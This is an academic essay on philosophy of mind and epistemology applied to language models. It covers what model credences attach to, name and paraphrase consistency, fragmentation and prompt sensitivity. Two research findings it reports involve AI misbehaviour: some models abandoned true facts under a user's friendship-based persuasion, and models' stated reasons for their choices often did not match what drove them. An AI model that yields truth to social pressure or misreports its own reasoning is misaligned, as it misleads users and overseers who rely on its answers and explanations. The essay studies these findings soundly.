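Frege's original puzzle was that "a is b" can be news to someone who already knows that a is a, even when a and b are the same thing. Chalmers turns this into a puzzle about probability. The scholar in his Tinasky example, Don Foster, starts with a credence of 0.5 that Wanda Tinasky is Tom Hawkins and 0.5 that she is the novelist Thomas Pynchon. Foster then finds similarities between Tinasky's letters and Hawkins's writings. Chalmers supposes that this evidence has a probability of 0.99 if Tinasky is Hawkins and 0.01 if she is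 not. Foster's new credence should be

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5} = 0.99$$

This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but it conflicts with referentialism, the view that the content of a belief depends only on the things and properties it is about. For a referentialist, if Tinasky was Hawkins, then Foster was certain of the content of "Tinasky is Hawkins" from the start, so his credence in it could not have risen from 0.5 to 0.99.

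Referentialism implies the wrong credence in a second case. Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has property P, that 10% of people with P have schizophrenia, and that the figure is 90% among people who also have property Q. He then sees that Mr Hyde has Q, but he doesn't know that Hyde is Jekyll. For a referentialist, "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" have the same content, so Utterson should raise his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia from 0.1 to 0.9, but he plainly has no reason to.

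A referentialist could reply that probability theory describes ideal reasoners, and that Foster and Utterson fall short of the ideal in the same way as someone who is unsure of a complicated logical truth. Chalmers answers that neither man has reasoned badly. Unlimited powers of logic would not help them, because they lack information. An ideal believer who knew every true identity would also have to know nearly everything else. We could introduce the name "Fred" for the truth value of any sentence, and the believer would have to know whether Fred is the value True, and so whether the sentence is true.

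If Chalmers is right, reasoning at length before answering should affect a language model's gaps over names differently from its gaps over mathematics. More reasoning can help with a hard theorem, but it can't reveal that two names belong to one person if nothing the model has read bears on the matter.

### Guises

Other referentialists think Foster has two credences in the same content. On their view, people believe a content under a guise, which is a way of thinking about it. Foster has a credence of 1 in the content under the guise that goes with "Tinasky is Tinasky", and a credence of 0.5 in it under another guise.

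Chalmers objects that a credence function can't give one content two values. A referentialist can repair this by assigning credences to pairs of a guise and a content, but then the pairs are the objects of credence. Fitts (2021), in *Can Bayesianism Solve Frege's Puzzle?*, responds that a credence function is a mathematical model of a believer. The model may need pairs as inputs even if the person's beliefs are about contents alone, so on this view the probabilities add nothing to Frege's puzzle. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, argues that each of several ways to extend the guise view to credence either runs into serious problems or requires accepting that it matters how we pick out the thing a credence is about.

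The two sides differ less than they seem to. In *Reply to David Braun's comments on "Probability and Propositions"*, Chalmers points out that Braun, a referentialist, also assigns credences to pairs of guises and contents when analysing rational belief. They disagree about what guises are. Braun is sympathetic to the idea that they resemble sentences in a language of thought, whereas Chalmers wants each guise to determine a set of scenarios, so that the usual mathematics of probability still applies. Both views allow Foster's two credences, and people testing a language model need not decide whether to call them credences in one content or two.

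Chalmers also argues against making ordinary sentences the objects of credence. In his example, someone in a hall of mirrors sees hundreds of red balls but knows that there are only three. Without putting it into words, he wonders whether that ball on his left is the same as that one on his right, and gives this a credence of about one third, so there is a credence but no sentence for it to attach to. The objection has less force against sententialism about a model that takes in only text. List raises a different difficulty, which applies to models as well as people. If credences attach to sentences, we need a further explanation of why a credence in "Orwell is a writer" should constrain the credence in "Orwell is an author".

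### London and Londres

The same problem can arise between languages. In *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, Lewis (1981) discusses Saul Kripke's case of Pierre, who speaks only French. Pierre has heard that a distant city called Londres is beautiful, and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without a dictionary or translator. He comes to accept "London is not pretty", but never realises that London is the city he knows as Londres.

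If we report Pierre's beliefs in the normal way, he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. Logic alone could never show him his mistake because, as Kripke puts it, he "lacks information, not logical acumen". He could reasonably be 90% confident of the French sentence and 10% confident of its English translation.

Lewis describes a possible world in which everything Pierre believes is true. In that world, Bristol was made beautiful and renamed after a Sir Ogdred Londer, so the French call it Londres. London has decayed into slums, so "London is pretty" is false there. So the belief Pierre expresses with "Londres est jolie" does not have the content that the sentence normally expresses. On Lewis's argument, contents could still be sets of possible situations, but we would have to choose the set by looking at how Pierre thinks of the city instead of by translating his words.

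### Situations the believer can't rule out

List shows how a believer can have different credences in the Orwell and Blair sentences and still obey the probability axioms. As in Garber's model, each possible world assigns true or false to every sentence in a limited set. List includes only the assignments that the believer cannot rule out, even if some are in fact impossible.

List's example has a credence of 0.8 that Orwell is a writer and 0.1 that Blair is. The following probabilities would produce them:

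| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| Orwell and Blair are both writers | 0.1 |
| Only Orwell is a writer | 0.7 |
| Only Blair is a writer | 0 |
| Neither is a writer | 0.2 |

If the believer can rule out that Orwell is a writer but not an author, "Orwell is an author" is true in the first two combinations and also gets 0.8. The theory therefore yields both judgements List began with. List also assumes that double negations cancel out, so a sentence and its double negation always get the same credence.

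The construction is very permissive, since one could excuse almost any gap by declaring that the believer can't rule out the awkward combination. To stop this, we need independent evidence of what the believer can rule out. With names, we can ask. Let $F$ be any ordinary property, such as being a writer. If $a$ is $b$, then $F$ is true of both or of neither, so the worlds in which only one of them has $F$ are all worlds in which $a$ is not $b$. It follows that

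$$|cr(Fa) - cr(Fb)| \leq 1 - cr(a = b)$$

Someone with credences of 0.8 and 0.1 can be at most 30% confident that Orwell is Blair. For someone who is 95% confident of it, the two credences can differ by at most 0.05.

The formula doesn't cover claims about what other people think. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) uses the example of Lois Lane, who may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is. A reader who knows that Superman is Clark Kent should still give different credences to "Lois believes Superman is a hero" and "Lois believes Clark Kent is a hero", because one can be true and the other false.

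### Which rewordings can change the content

The table compares six theories of what credences attach to. "Yes" means the theory allows different credences in the two members of a pair.

| Pair | Sets of situations | Structured contents | Senses or guises | Topic-sensitive contents | Sentences | Token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with an extra space or a small typo | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
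| Synonyms, such as "writer" and "author" | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Active and passive | No | Depends | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A sentence and its double negation | No | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two names for one thing | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hard and an easy mathematical truth | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sentence and its translation | No | No | Depends | No | Yes | Yes |

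The first column uses the set of situations in which a sentence is true on its normal meaning, rather than the sets that Lewis or Chalmers would choose. The structured contents are Russellian, so they are built from objects and properties. Using a different name for Orwell doesn't change their parts, but a double negation adds two negations. The passive has a different content if "directed" and "was directed by" stand for two relations, but not if they stand for one relation described from either end.

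Senses and guises can also be defined in more than one way. If they have parts, a sentence and its double negation have different senses. Chalmers uses sets of scenarios, which have no parts and are the same for every mathematical truth, so he adds structure to distinguish these truths. A sentence and its translation normally have the same sense, but they don't for Kripke's Pierre.

A topic-sensitive content combines a set of situations with a subject matter. "3 + 7 = 10" and "all elephants are elephants" are true in every situation, but only the second is about elephants. The table treats the subject matter as the thing a sentence is about, so the names "Orwell" and "Blair" give the same topic. It is unsettled whether differences in subject matter should affect rational credence. An abstract on PhilArchive presents a case in which intuitions about independent evidence suggest that they should,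 and treats the result as a paradox.

In the table, strings that differ only in spacing or obvious typos count as the same sentence, as they do for readers. But a typo in a name may make it look like somebody else's name, and the pair of sentences then belongs in the row for two names.

### Reading a model's numbers by the table

Suppose a model gives 0.70 to one sentence in a pair and 0.50 to the other. If the sentences differ only by an extra space, only the theory in the table that attaches credences to token sequences allows two credences. Given the objections to that theory, the gap is much more likely to be an error, either in the model or in how the researcher obtained the numbers.

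If a model's confidence differs between two sentences that differ only by a synonym, its credences might be in sentences, but no theory of contents between truth conditions and sentences can accommodate the difference. The same is true of an active sentence and its passive, except on the version of structured contents with two relations. That version allows two credences, but it gives no reason why anyone who understands both sentences should be more confident of one than the other. Double negation is similar, although a reasoner with little time might misjudge a long sentence with many negations because it is hard to follow.

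Nearly every theory of content allows a model to be certain that 3 + 7 = 10 and unsure of a difficult theorem. Such a gap in confidence is therefore evidence against little except the coarse-grained view, on which all mathematical truths have the same content. Even someone who holds that view can attribute the gap to the model's limited reasoning.

Names test the middle option more directly, because they distinguish senses and guises from structured and topic-sensitive contents. If a model's credence changes when one name for a thing replaces another, its beliefs may be fine-grained and entirely rational, but only if it is unsure that the names refer to the same thing. The same condition applies to translations. A chatbot that readily translates "Londres" as "London" can't be excused, as Kripke's Pierre can, by not knowing that they name the same city.

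Testing several rows on the same model would help. If an extra space moves the model's answers by 0.05 on average, a gap of 0.05 between two names needs no explanation in terms of guises. A gap of 0.30 that disappears once the prompt states that the names refer to one person would fit the middle option well. Sententialists could also explain the disappearance as the effect of learning that two sentences are equivalent, but they would have no special reason to expect names to behave differently from synonyms.

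### Experiments that swap names

Few experiments have this form. Researchers have long varied the wording of questions, but according to *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025), no known benchmark of factual knowledge had analysed alternative names for the thing a question is about. The main experiment since then is in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026).

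They took names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. For each of 14,672 facts, they wrote one question using the article's title and at least one otherwise identical question using a redirect. They gave the resulting 15,888 pairs to 13 models. A pair counted as consistent if the model got both questions right or both wrong.

In a pilot study on another set of questions, the model Pythia-12B was inconsistent on 23.7% of pairs. For example, it correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but answered that Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, is an actor. Sometimes it did better with the less official name. It gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one, soccer, for Pepillo II, another name for the same man.

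In the main experiment, all 13 models changed some of their answers when the name changed. They were most consistent when the two names differed only in details such as accents, capitals or punctuation, and much less consistent with pseudonyms, other alternative names and abbreviations. Consistency was generally in between for common errors, including misspellings. The pattern was much the same when Nishida and colleagues reworded the questions.

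This is roughly the order that a theory of senses or guises would predict, since a missing accent rarely makes a reader think of a different person and a pseudonym often does. But pseudonyms also look less like the original name than respellings do, so a model that reacted only to the letters would produce a similar order. Some details favour this explanation based on spelling. Initials were especially hard for the models, while longer versions of a name caused less trouble, possibly because they share words with the title.

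Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name appeared in training text. Models were more accurate with common names, as one would expect if they learned facts separately for each name. But accuracy also tended to rise with how often a person or thing was mentioned under all its names combined, even after controlling for the frequency of the name in the question. So what a model learns under one name seems to help it somewhat with the others.

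None of this measures credence directly, since a small change in confidence can flip an answer and a large one may leave it the same. The comparison also counts two different wrong answers as consistent, and it doesn't establish whether a model that failed on Jack Back had learned that he is David Guetta. If it hadn't, its answer reflects ignorance rather than incoherence. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) sets out to test that kind of knowledge, for instance whether models recognise that "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team.

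An experiment with drug names comes closer to checking both things. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic names with brand names in 726 medical exam questions, and two physicians removed any question that the change had made inaccurate or ambiguous. Accuracy fell by 4% on average. Llama-3-70B, one of the stronger open models at the time, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%.

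The researchers also gave the models a multiple-choice test on matching brand names to generic names, and the larger models scored over 97%. Ignorance that the names refer to one drug can therefore explain only some of the fall in accuracy, and it mostly doesn't excuse the models as it excuses Foster and Pierre. The models could match the names when asked to, but didn't reliably use the match when answering a question about treatment. This resembles the reversal curse.

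Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions. They found that 99% of the test questions from one of their two sources, and 34% from the other, overlapped with a large public collection of training text. Accuracy fell further on the source with less overlap. That makes sense if a memorised question is still recognisable after one name changes, but it also means memorised wording can't easily account for the whole effect.

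Another possibility is that the names themselves carry information. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that for 12–18% of the drugs tested, Olmo 3's answers appeared to depend on parts of the name, such as the ending "-olol". Someone who has never heard of metoprolol can guess from its ending that it is a beta blocker, but the brand name Lopressor offers no such clue. A difference in confidence could then be reasonable for a model that hasn't connected the two names, while a model that has connected them can use the clue whichever name it is given.

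In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) removed Pierre's excuse by having GPT-3.5 translate or paraphrase a question itself, then answer the original and its own version separately. If it answers that the capital of Morocco is Marrakesh in English and "Marrakesch" in German, it is wrong but consistent. They tested five languages on simple facts and four standard sets of language tasks, and found many inconsistencies even on the simple facts. Their analyses traced these to how the model handled the task in each wording, not merely to bad translations. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the design would work equally well on a new one.

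The formula for names suggests an equally direct test. A researcher could measure a model's credences that Jack Back is David Guetta, that Jack Back is a DJ, and that David Guetta is a DJ. If the first is 0.95 and the other two differ by 0.30, the three credences are incoherent on any theory of guises.

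## The view that a model has coarse beliefs which prompts express unevenly

We can naturally describe the larger models in the drug-name experiment as knowing which names referred to the same drug but sometimes failing to use that knowledge. If that is right, we don't need to attribute to them beliefs about sentences, or beliefs with contents finer than sets of possible situations. A model could have one coarse-grained belief about a drug or a film and express it well after some prompts and badly after others.

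Two philosophical theories of belief support this description. According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour as a whole, so it can believe something and still occasionally give a wrong answer. According to fragmentation, a believer's information is divided into parts, and different tasks or questions bring up different parts.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

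Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the idea that a language model, like a photocopier or printing press, passes on content that people created. This idea makes it hard to explain why models sometimes seem to use new names for new things, which is easy to explain if they have beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has such attitudes if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. They add that a system doesn't need to be conscious or intelligent to have attitudes in this sense, and that very simple creatures could have them.

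*AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the theory to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On their version, the beliefs and desires must make the behaviour rational, and behaviour includes actions as well as words. This favours coarse contents. Someone who liked *Fight Club*, believes Fincher directed it, and wants another film by the same director will look for one by Fincher. The plan works if Fincher directed *Fight Club* and fails if he didn't, whether the person thinks of this in the active or the passive voice. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis both connected belief to action in this way and took contents to be sets of possible situations.

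Credences in sentences fit less easily into a theory of action than credences in coarse contents do. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine someone who can press a piano key with the left ring finger, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If equivalent sentences can have different credences, the same movement can have two expected values, depending on which description is used to calculate them. A sententialist could add a rule for choosing the description, but someone who thinks equivalent sentences share one coarse content doesn't need one.

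Dispositionalism is a close relative of interpretationism. Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Elga and Rayo quote, describes the belief that there is beer in the fridge as a cluster of dispositions. The believer tends to say so when it is relevant, to look in the fridge when they want a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, and to be surprised if the fridge is empty. For a chatbot, the belief that Fincher directed *Fight Club* might include naming him when someone asks who directed it, listing the film among his works, and correcting a user who credits Martin Scorsese. If the model does all this but answers "No" to one oddly worded question, it still has most of the dispositions, so the "No" is an error of expression, like a slip of the tongue.

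This view avoids Keeling and Street's objection that any choice of prompt is arbitrary, because no single prompt fixes the belief. But Keeling and Street take a credence to be a real state that helps cause behaviour, while an interpretationist doesn't look for a further state behind the pattern of behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are closer to interpretationism. They argue that methods for reading beliefs off a model's internal workings are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour.

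### Predicting a model's choices

If a model's behaviour has the kind of pattern these theories require, we should be able to infer the pattern from some of its choices and use it to predict others. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tried this with four families of models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. In one set of problems, they asked the model to choose whichever of two drugs would most improve a patient's outcome over five years. Each drug was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither was ever better in every respect.

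Freedman and Toni estimated from each model's choices how much weight it gave to each quality. Let $d_f$ be the number of steps by which option A beats option B on quality $f$, and let $\beta_f$ be the weight of that quality. The probability $p$ of choosing A is then given by

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f \, d_f$$

where $\beta_0$ allows for a general preference for one position. Suppose $\beta_0$ is 0, efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety has 0.8. If A is one step better on efficacy, B is one step better on safety, and they are otherwise equal, the right-hand side is 0.4 and the model should choose A about 60% of the time. Efficacy is the quality that contributes most to that choice.

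Over three subjects (drugs, public policy and software), the estimates predicted 80.4% of the models' choices in new problems. When a model explained its choices, the quality it named as most important matched the one inferred from its behaviour only 61.0% of the time. Near-ties account for some of the mismatches, but the two still differed in 11.0% of the cases where one quality stood out most clearly. In 314 cases of disagreement, Freedman and Toni removed one quality from the problem to see whether the choice would change. It changed 59.2% of the time when they removed the quality inferred from behaviour, but only 36.0% when they removed the one the model had named.

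Since the prompt set the goal, the weights plausibly reflect something like beliefs about what helps patients, and not just the model's preferences. An interpretationist would trust the weights over the model's stated reasons because the weights explain more of its behaviour. Freedman and Toni use the term "superficial belief", following Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on stable outward patterns rather than on what is inside a system, and they claim only a weak form of such belief. They varied the order of the options and qualities but did not paraphrase any claim. Even without paraphrasing, two runs of the same problem led to the same choice only 73.3% of the time.

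### How much error to excuse

An interpreter who can dismiss any inconvenient answer as a slip can ascribe any belief to anything. Interpretationism therefore needs a limit on error, but the limit can't be a fixed percentage, because it matters whether the errors form a pattern. Suppose a researcher uses 200 equivalent wordings, half active and half passive, to ask a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If the model answers "Yes" to 190 and the other ten have nothing in common, it probably believes that he did and slipped ten times. If it answers "Yes" to 95 of the active questions but only 10 of the passive ones, calling the other 95 answers slips would ignore an obvious pattern. An interpreter should excuse errors only when no comparably simple hypothesis predicts them. The case for excusing them is stronger if something unrelated to the film explains them, such as a typo in the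 question or a general tendency to agree with the user.

On this view, a model's desires could also explain why its answers change when its beliefs don't. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for conversations in which models would give up well-established claims, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Some models accepted that the capital is Barcelona after the user persuaded them that they were the user's friends and that friendship requires trust. The conversations show that such reversals can happen, but they don't measure how often, and some newer models resisted pressure that had worked on older ones.

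An interpreter could say that these models changed their minds about Spain, or that they still believed the capital was Madrid but wanted to please the user. If the interpreter can attribute any convenient desire to a model, no answer can count against its having a particular belief. The second interpretation is credible only if it predicts something else, for example that the model would still direct someone visiting the Spanish parliament to Madrid later in the same conversation.

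The pattern may also be too loose to determine an exact credence. If a bet returns a dollar if Fincher directed the film, and a model accepts it at any price up to 80 cents but refuses it above 95 cents, then 0.85 and 0.92 both fit the model's behaviour. An interpretationist can accept this and say that the model is fairly sure, without choosing between the two numbers. Researchers who infer a latent belief from many decisions, as in the experiment on framed decision tasks, want a more precise answer and so need more data.

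### Information available for one purpose only

When a model's wrong answers do form a pattern, fragmentation offers another way to keep coarse contents. The idea goes back to Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Elga and Rayo adapt one of his cases in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019). Andy acts as though Charing Cross Road runs east–west when he walks to Leicester Square, but as though it runs north–south when he takes the train. He relies on a consistent picture of London for each journey, but the two pictures conflict.

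Information can also be available for one purpose but not another. A phone book sorted by number contains the same listings as an ordinary one, but only the first lets you quickly find who has a given number. Elga and Rayo describe a man named Jack whose memory works like the ordinary phone book. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't think of her name when asked who lives there. Similarly, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, could not name her son.

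If we say Jack believes that Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we deny that he believes it, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore use an access table, which lists the situations in which someone has to use information and the information available to them in each. These situations, which they call elicitation conditions, can be questions or tasks such as addressing a letter. In their 2021 paper, each row of the table contains a credence function that obeys the probability axioms and is defined over sets of possible worlds.

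Consider a model that correctly answers "Yes" to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" but "No" to "Was Fight Club directed by Fincher?". Part of its access table might look like this:

| Elicitation condition | Fincher directed *Fight Club* | Someone else directed it | Fincher has directed at least one film |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question mentions the director first | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| The question mentions the film first | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

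Within each row, the first two credences add up to 1 and the third is at least as high as the first, as the axioms require. The only conflict is between the rows. A gambler could still exploit that conflict, but each of the model's answers makes sense given the information available at the time. Elga and Rayo report that Stalnaker defended divided believers on similar grounds. Each of a person's actions can be rational because it is guided by a coherent picture, even if no single picture guides them all.

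The table also shows a difference that an average would lose. Elga and Rayo compare two witnesses to a crime. One picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a beardless face, and the other does the reverse. Both are confused about the beard, but they will behave differently at the next line-up. Similarly, a model with the table's two rows swapped would have the same average credence, 0.55, that Fincher directed the film, but one model would answer "Yes" where the other answers "No".

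It is less clear what a fragmented model believes overall. We could say that it is confident of whatever has a high credence in at least one row of its access table, but then this model would be confident both that Fincher directed the film and that someone else did. If we instead required a high credence in every row, Jack wouldn't believe that Ogden lives in 23-H, though he plainly remembers it. Elga and Rayo reject both rules and ascribe a set of beliefs to someone when the behaviour it predicts is similar enough to the behaviour the access table predicts. Fragmentation therefore needs something like interpretationism to say what a divided believer believes, and there may be no good answer in a case as evenly divided as this one.

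### When every prompt has its own fragment

So far, the view lets a theorist add a row for every prompt. The model with credences of 0.70 and 0.50 in the active and passive sentences about Fincher would then have two rows. Any set of outputs would fit some table, and the view would become sententialism. Elga and Rayo discuss a similar worry, which they trace to Aaron Norby and other critics, that a table with too many rows only lists dispositions and explains none of them. They reply that the conditions should be fine enough to account for as much of someone's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically.

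Of the 200 questions about Fincher, the model answered "Yes" to 95 in the active voice and 10 in the passive. Three descriptions of the model fit these answers, some better than others.

| Description | Number of entries | Answers it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One belief that Fincher directed the film | 1 | 105 of 200 |
| One fragment for active questions and one for passive | 2 | 185 of 200 |
| One fragment for each question | 200 | 200 of 200 |

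The last description fits perfectly because it copies the data, but it predicts nothing about a new wording. The description with two fragments predicts "No" for the next passive question, so a researcher can test it.

Two fragments that differ only in grammatical voice are very close to two families of sentences, which the reversal experiments suggested are what credences attach to. To be something more, a fragment has to be coherent and cover many subjects. In everything it does under the condition in the second row of the access table, a model described by that row should treat it as unlikely that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If the next question also starts with the film and asks for its director, the model should usually name someone else. Sententialism gives no reason to expect this. The same division should appear with other films, in other languages and in tasks that don't ask the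 model to assess a sentence.

Elga and Rayo's examples often involve different tasks. In one, a patient with a visual disorder can't report the angle of a slot but holds a card at the right angle when putting it through. In another, cyclists begin a right turn by steering left, though most would say they steer right. The drug-name experiment resembles these cases, since matching names and answering exam questions are different tasks. A model whose answer changes when a verb is switched from active to passive is a much weaker candidate for having fragments, because the task is the same.

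Fragmentation does have one clear advantage over attaching a single set of credences to sentences. Anyone who understands "and" should be at least as confident that it is sunny as that it is sunny and windy. Suppose that someone's credences, $q$, respect every entailment as obvious as this one. Elga and Rayo point out that a long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps, from $A_1$ to $A_2$ and so on up to $A_n$. Then

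$$q(A_1) \leq q(A_2) \leq \dots \leq q(A_n)$$

and the credences also respect the entailment from $A_1$ to $A_n$, however hard it is to see. A single credence function therefore can't respect all the obvious entailments and miss all the difficult ones. With several rows, different steps can be available in different conditions, so someone can understand every step and still miss the conclusion. For paraphrases, a series of small and obviously harmless rewordings would force equal credences in the first and last sentences, unless the steps are available only in different rows.

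Elga and Rayo's explanation of ignorance of logic depends on sentences again. A necessary truth holds in every possible world, so each row must give it a credence of 1. But a row can lack information about words, because it can include worlds in which "and" has a different meaning. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives a simpler example. Someone in a T-shirt can be sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but unsure whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature, because they don't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Ignorance of this kind can't explain the Fincher case when the chatbot can explain the passive voice, so a defender of fragmentation has to say that the chatbot knows what the words mean but fails to use that knowledge.

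Schwarz finds fragmentation promising but too crude. A chess player may overlook a checkmate two moves away despite knowing everything needed to foresee it. People can typically combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and a simple division into fragments doesn't explain why. He suspects the underlying problem is retrieving information in the format a task requires. If language models have a similar problem, their consistency should decline gradually as a question requires more steps, with no sharp boundary between fragments. A plain paraphrase requires only one step, so this difficulty can't account for a large gap between active and passive questions.

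### The comparison with people

The framing of a question also affects people's judgements, as support theory predicts, yet few of us conclude that people have no beliefs about the world. Sensitivity to wording therefore can't by itself rule out coarse beliefs in a model. But people also show what they believe by what they do, as when Jack addresses a letter to Ogden without anyone asking him about her. Most of a chatbot's behaviour is text, so it is harder to tell a belief about the world from a habit with words.

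Agents that act on their own plans provide more evidence. *AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a written record of memories and goals, and suggests that the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in its record. An interpretationist would still look at what the agent does with the sentence. One agent the paper discusses had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. If its record contains the time of the party, the agent should invite guests for that time and prepare the room beforehand, whatever words it uses.

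People can also carry a correction from one situation to another. In Elga and Rayo's model of reasoning, someone who makes a logical discovery adds it to every row of the table. Elga and Rayo argue that rational people often have reason to think in ways that unify their beliefs. A chatbot with fixed weights can use a discovery later in the same conversation, but the next conversation starts without it unless software has saved it. Its answers to two equivalent questions can therefore keep disagreeing across separate conversations, even if it reconciles them when it considers the questions together. A person's answers usually wouldn't keep disagreeing like this.

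Human framing effects are also easiest to reconcile with coarse beliefs when the wording reminds people of cases they had overlooked, as support theory describes. Changing a sentence from active to passive doesn't bring new cases to mind. If someone confidently said that Fincher directed *Fight Club* but denied that *Fight Club* was directed by Fincher, we would sooner suspect that they had misheard or were guessing than that they had a divided but otherwise coherent view of the film.

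## How much answers still vary with wording

Suppose a model gives 0.70 for the active sentence about Fincher and 0.50 for the passive one. If further runs of either question would produce answers anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75, both numbers could be noisy readings of one degree of belief near 0.60. If the active sentence gets about 0.70 on every run and the passive one about 0.50, asking again won't remove the disagreement. Asking each question only once isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

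### Paraphrased facts and prompt formats

Researchers measured sensitivity to wording well before chatbots became common. Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns for 38 relations. A model counts as consistent on this benchmark if its answer stays the same across paraphrases (*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, 2023). Models of the time, such as BERT, were generally inconsistent. Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that the formatting of a prompt alone could change the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measured more than whether answers were right, with an index that also rises when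 the probability of the same response varies between rewordings.

Part of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates with different instructions and answer formats. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the scoring method that Holtzman and colleagues had criticised, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged Gemma-2's answers by their meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

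But individual answers can change even when the average is steady. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right in each of two wordings could miss a different 20 each time, so that 40 answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect across the 12 templates. For the hardest science questions, the figure was only 52%.

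*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much each part of a test adds to the uncertainty of an average score. On MMLU, the wording of the prompt contributed only 2.7% of that uncertainty, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts. This stability is useful for ranking models, but it is little evidence about a model's confidence in a particular claim, since effects that differ from question to question mostly cancel in an average. The four prompts also left the questions unchanged.

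### Rewording a question and repeating it

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, reworded benchmark questions. A language model wrote the paraphrases, other models checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and human annotators agreed with the check on 97–98% of the pairs they saw. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the median model answered 55% of the questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. On MMLU, the figure was 37%.

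To find out how much of this variation was chance, the researchers gave four older models seven wordings of each question and collected five answers per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording.

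These two rates reveal how far apart the wordings are. Let $p$ and $q$ be a model's chances of answering correctly in two wordings. Two answers to different wordings differ in correctness with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two answers to the same wording do so with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, depending on which one it is. If we subtract the average of the last two from the first, what remains is

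$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right] = (p-q)^2$$

For Qwen-3 8B, the difference averages 0.106 over questions, which corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of about 0.33 between the chances of a correct answer in two wordings. This gap could come from a minority of questions on which the wording almost entirely determines whether the model answers correctly, with little effect on the rest. More samples would not remove the gap, however it is spread across questions.

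Some disagreement between wordings persists, at least in these models. The differences in confidence may be small, since a slight shift around one half can be enough to flip an answer.

Stated probabilities avoid this problem, but they also vary by chance. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a forecasting system built on GPT-5.4 answered 50 prediction-market questions five times each, and its answers to the same question had an average standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. With roughly normal noise of that size, two runs of the same question would differ by at least 7 points about a fifth of the time. Gemini's 3% and 10% for the death toll in a conflict between India and Pakistan differ by 7 points, so if each was a single answer, the pair alone is weak evidence that wording had an effect, although noise is probably smaller near 3% than near 50%.

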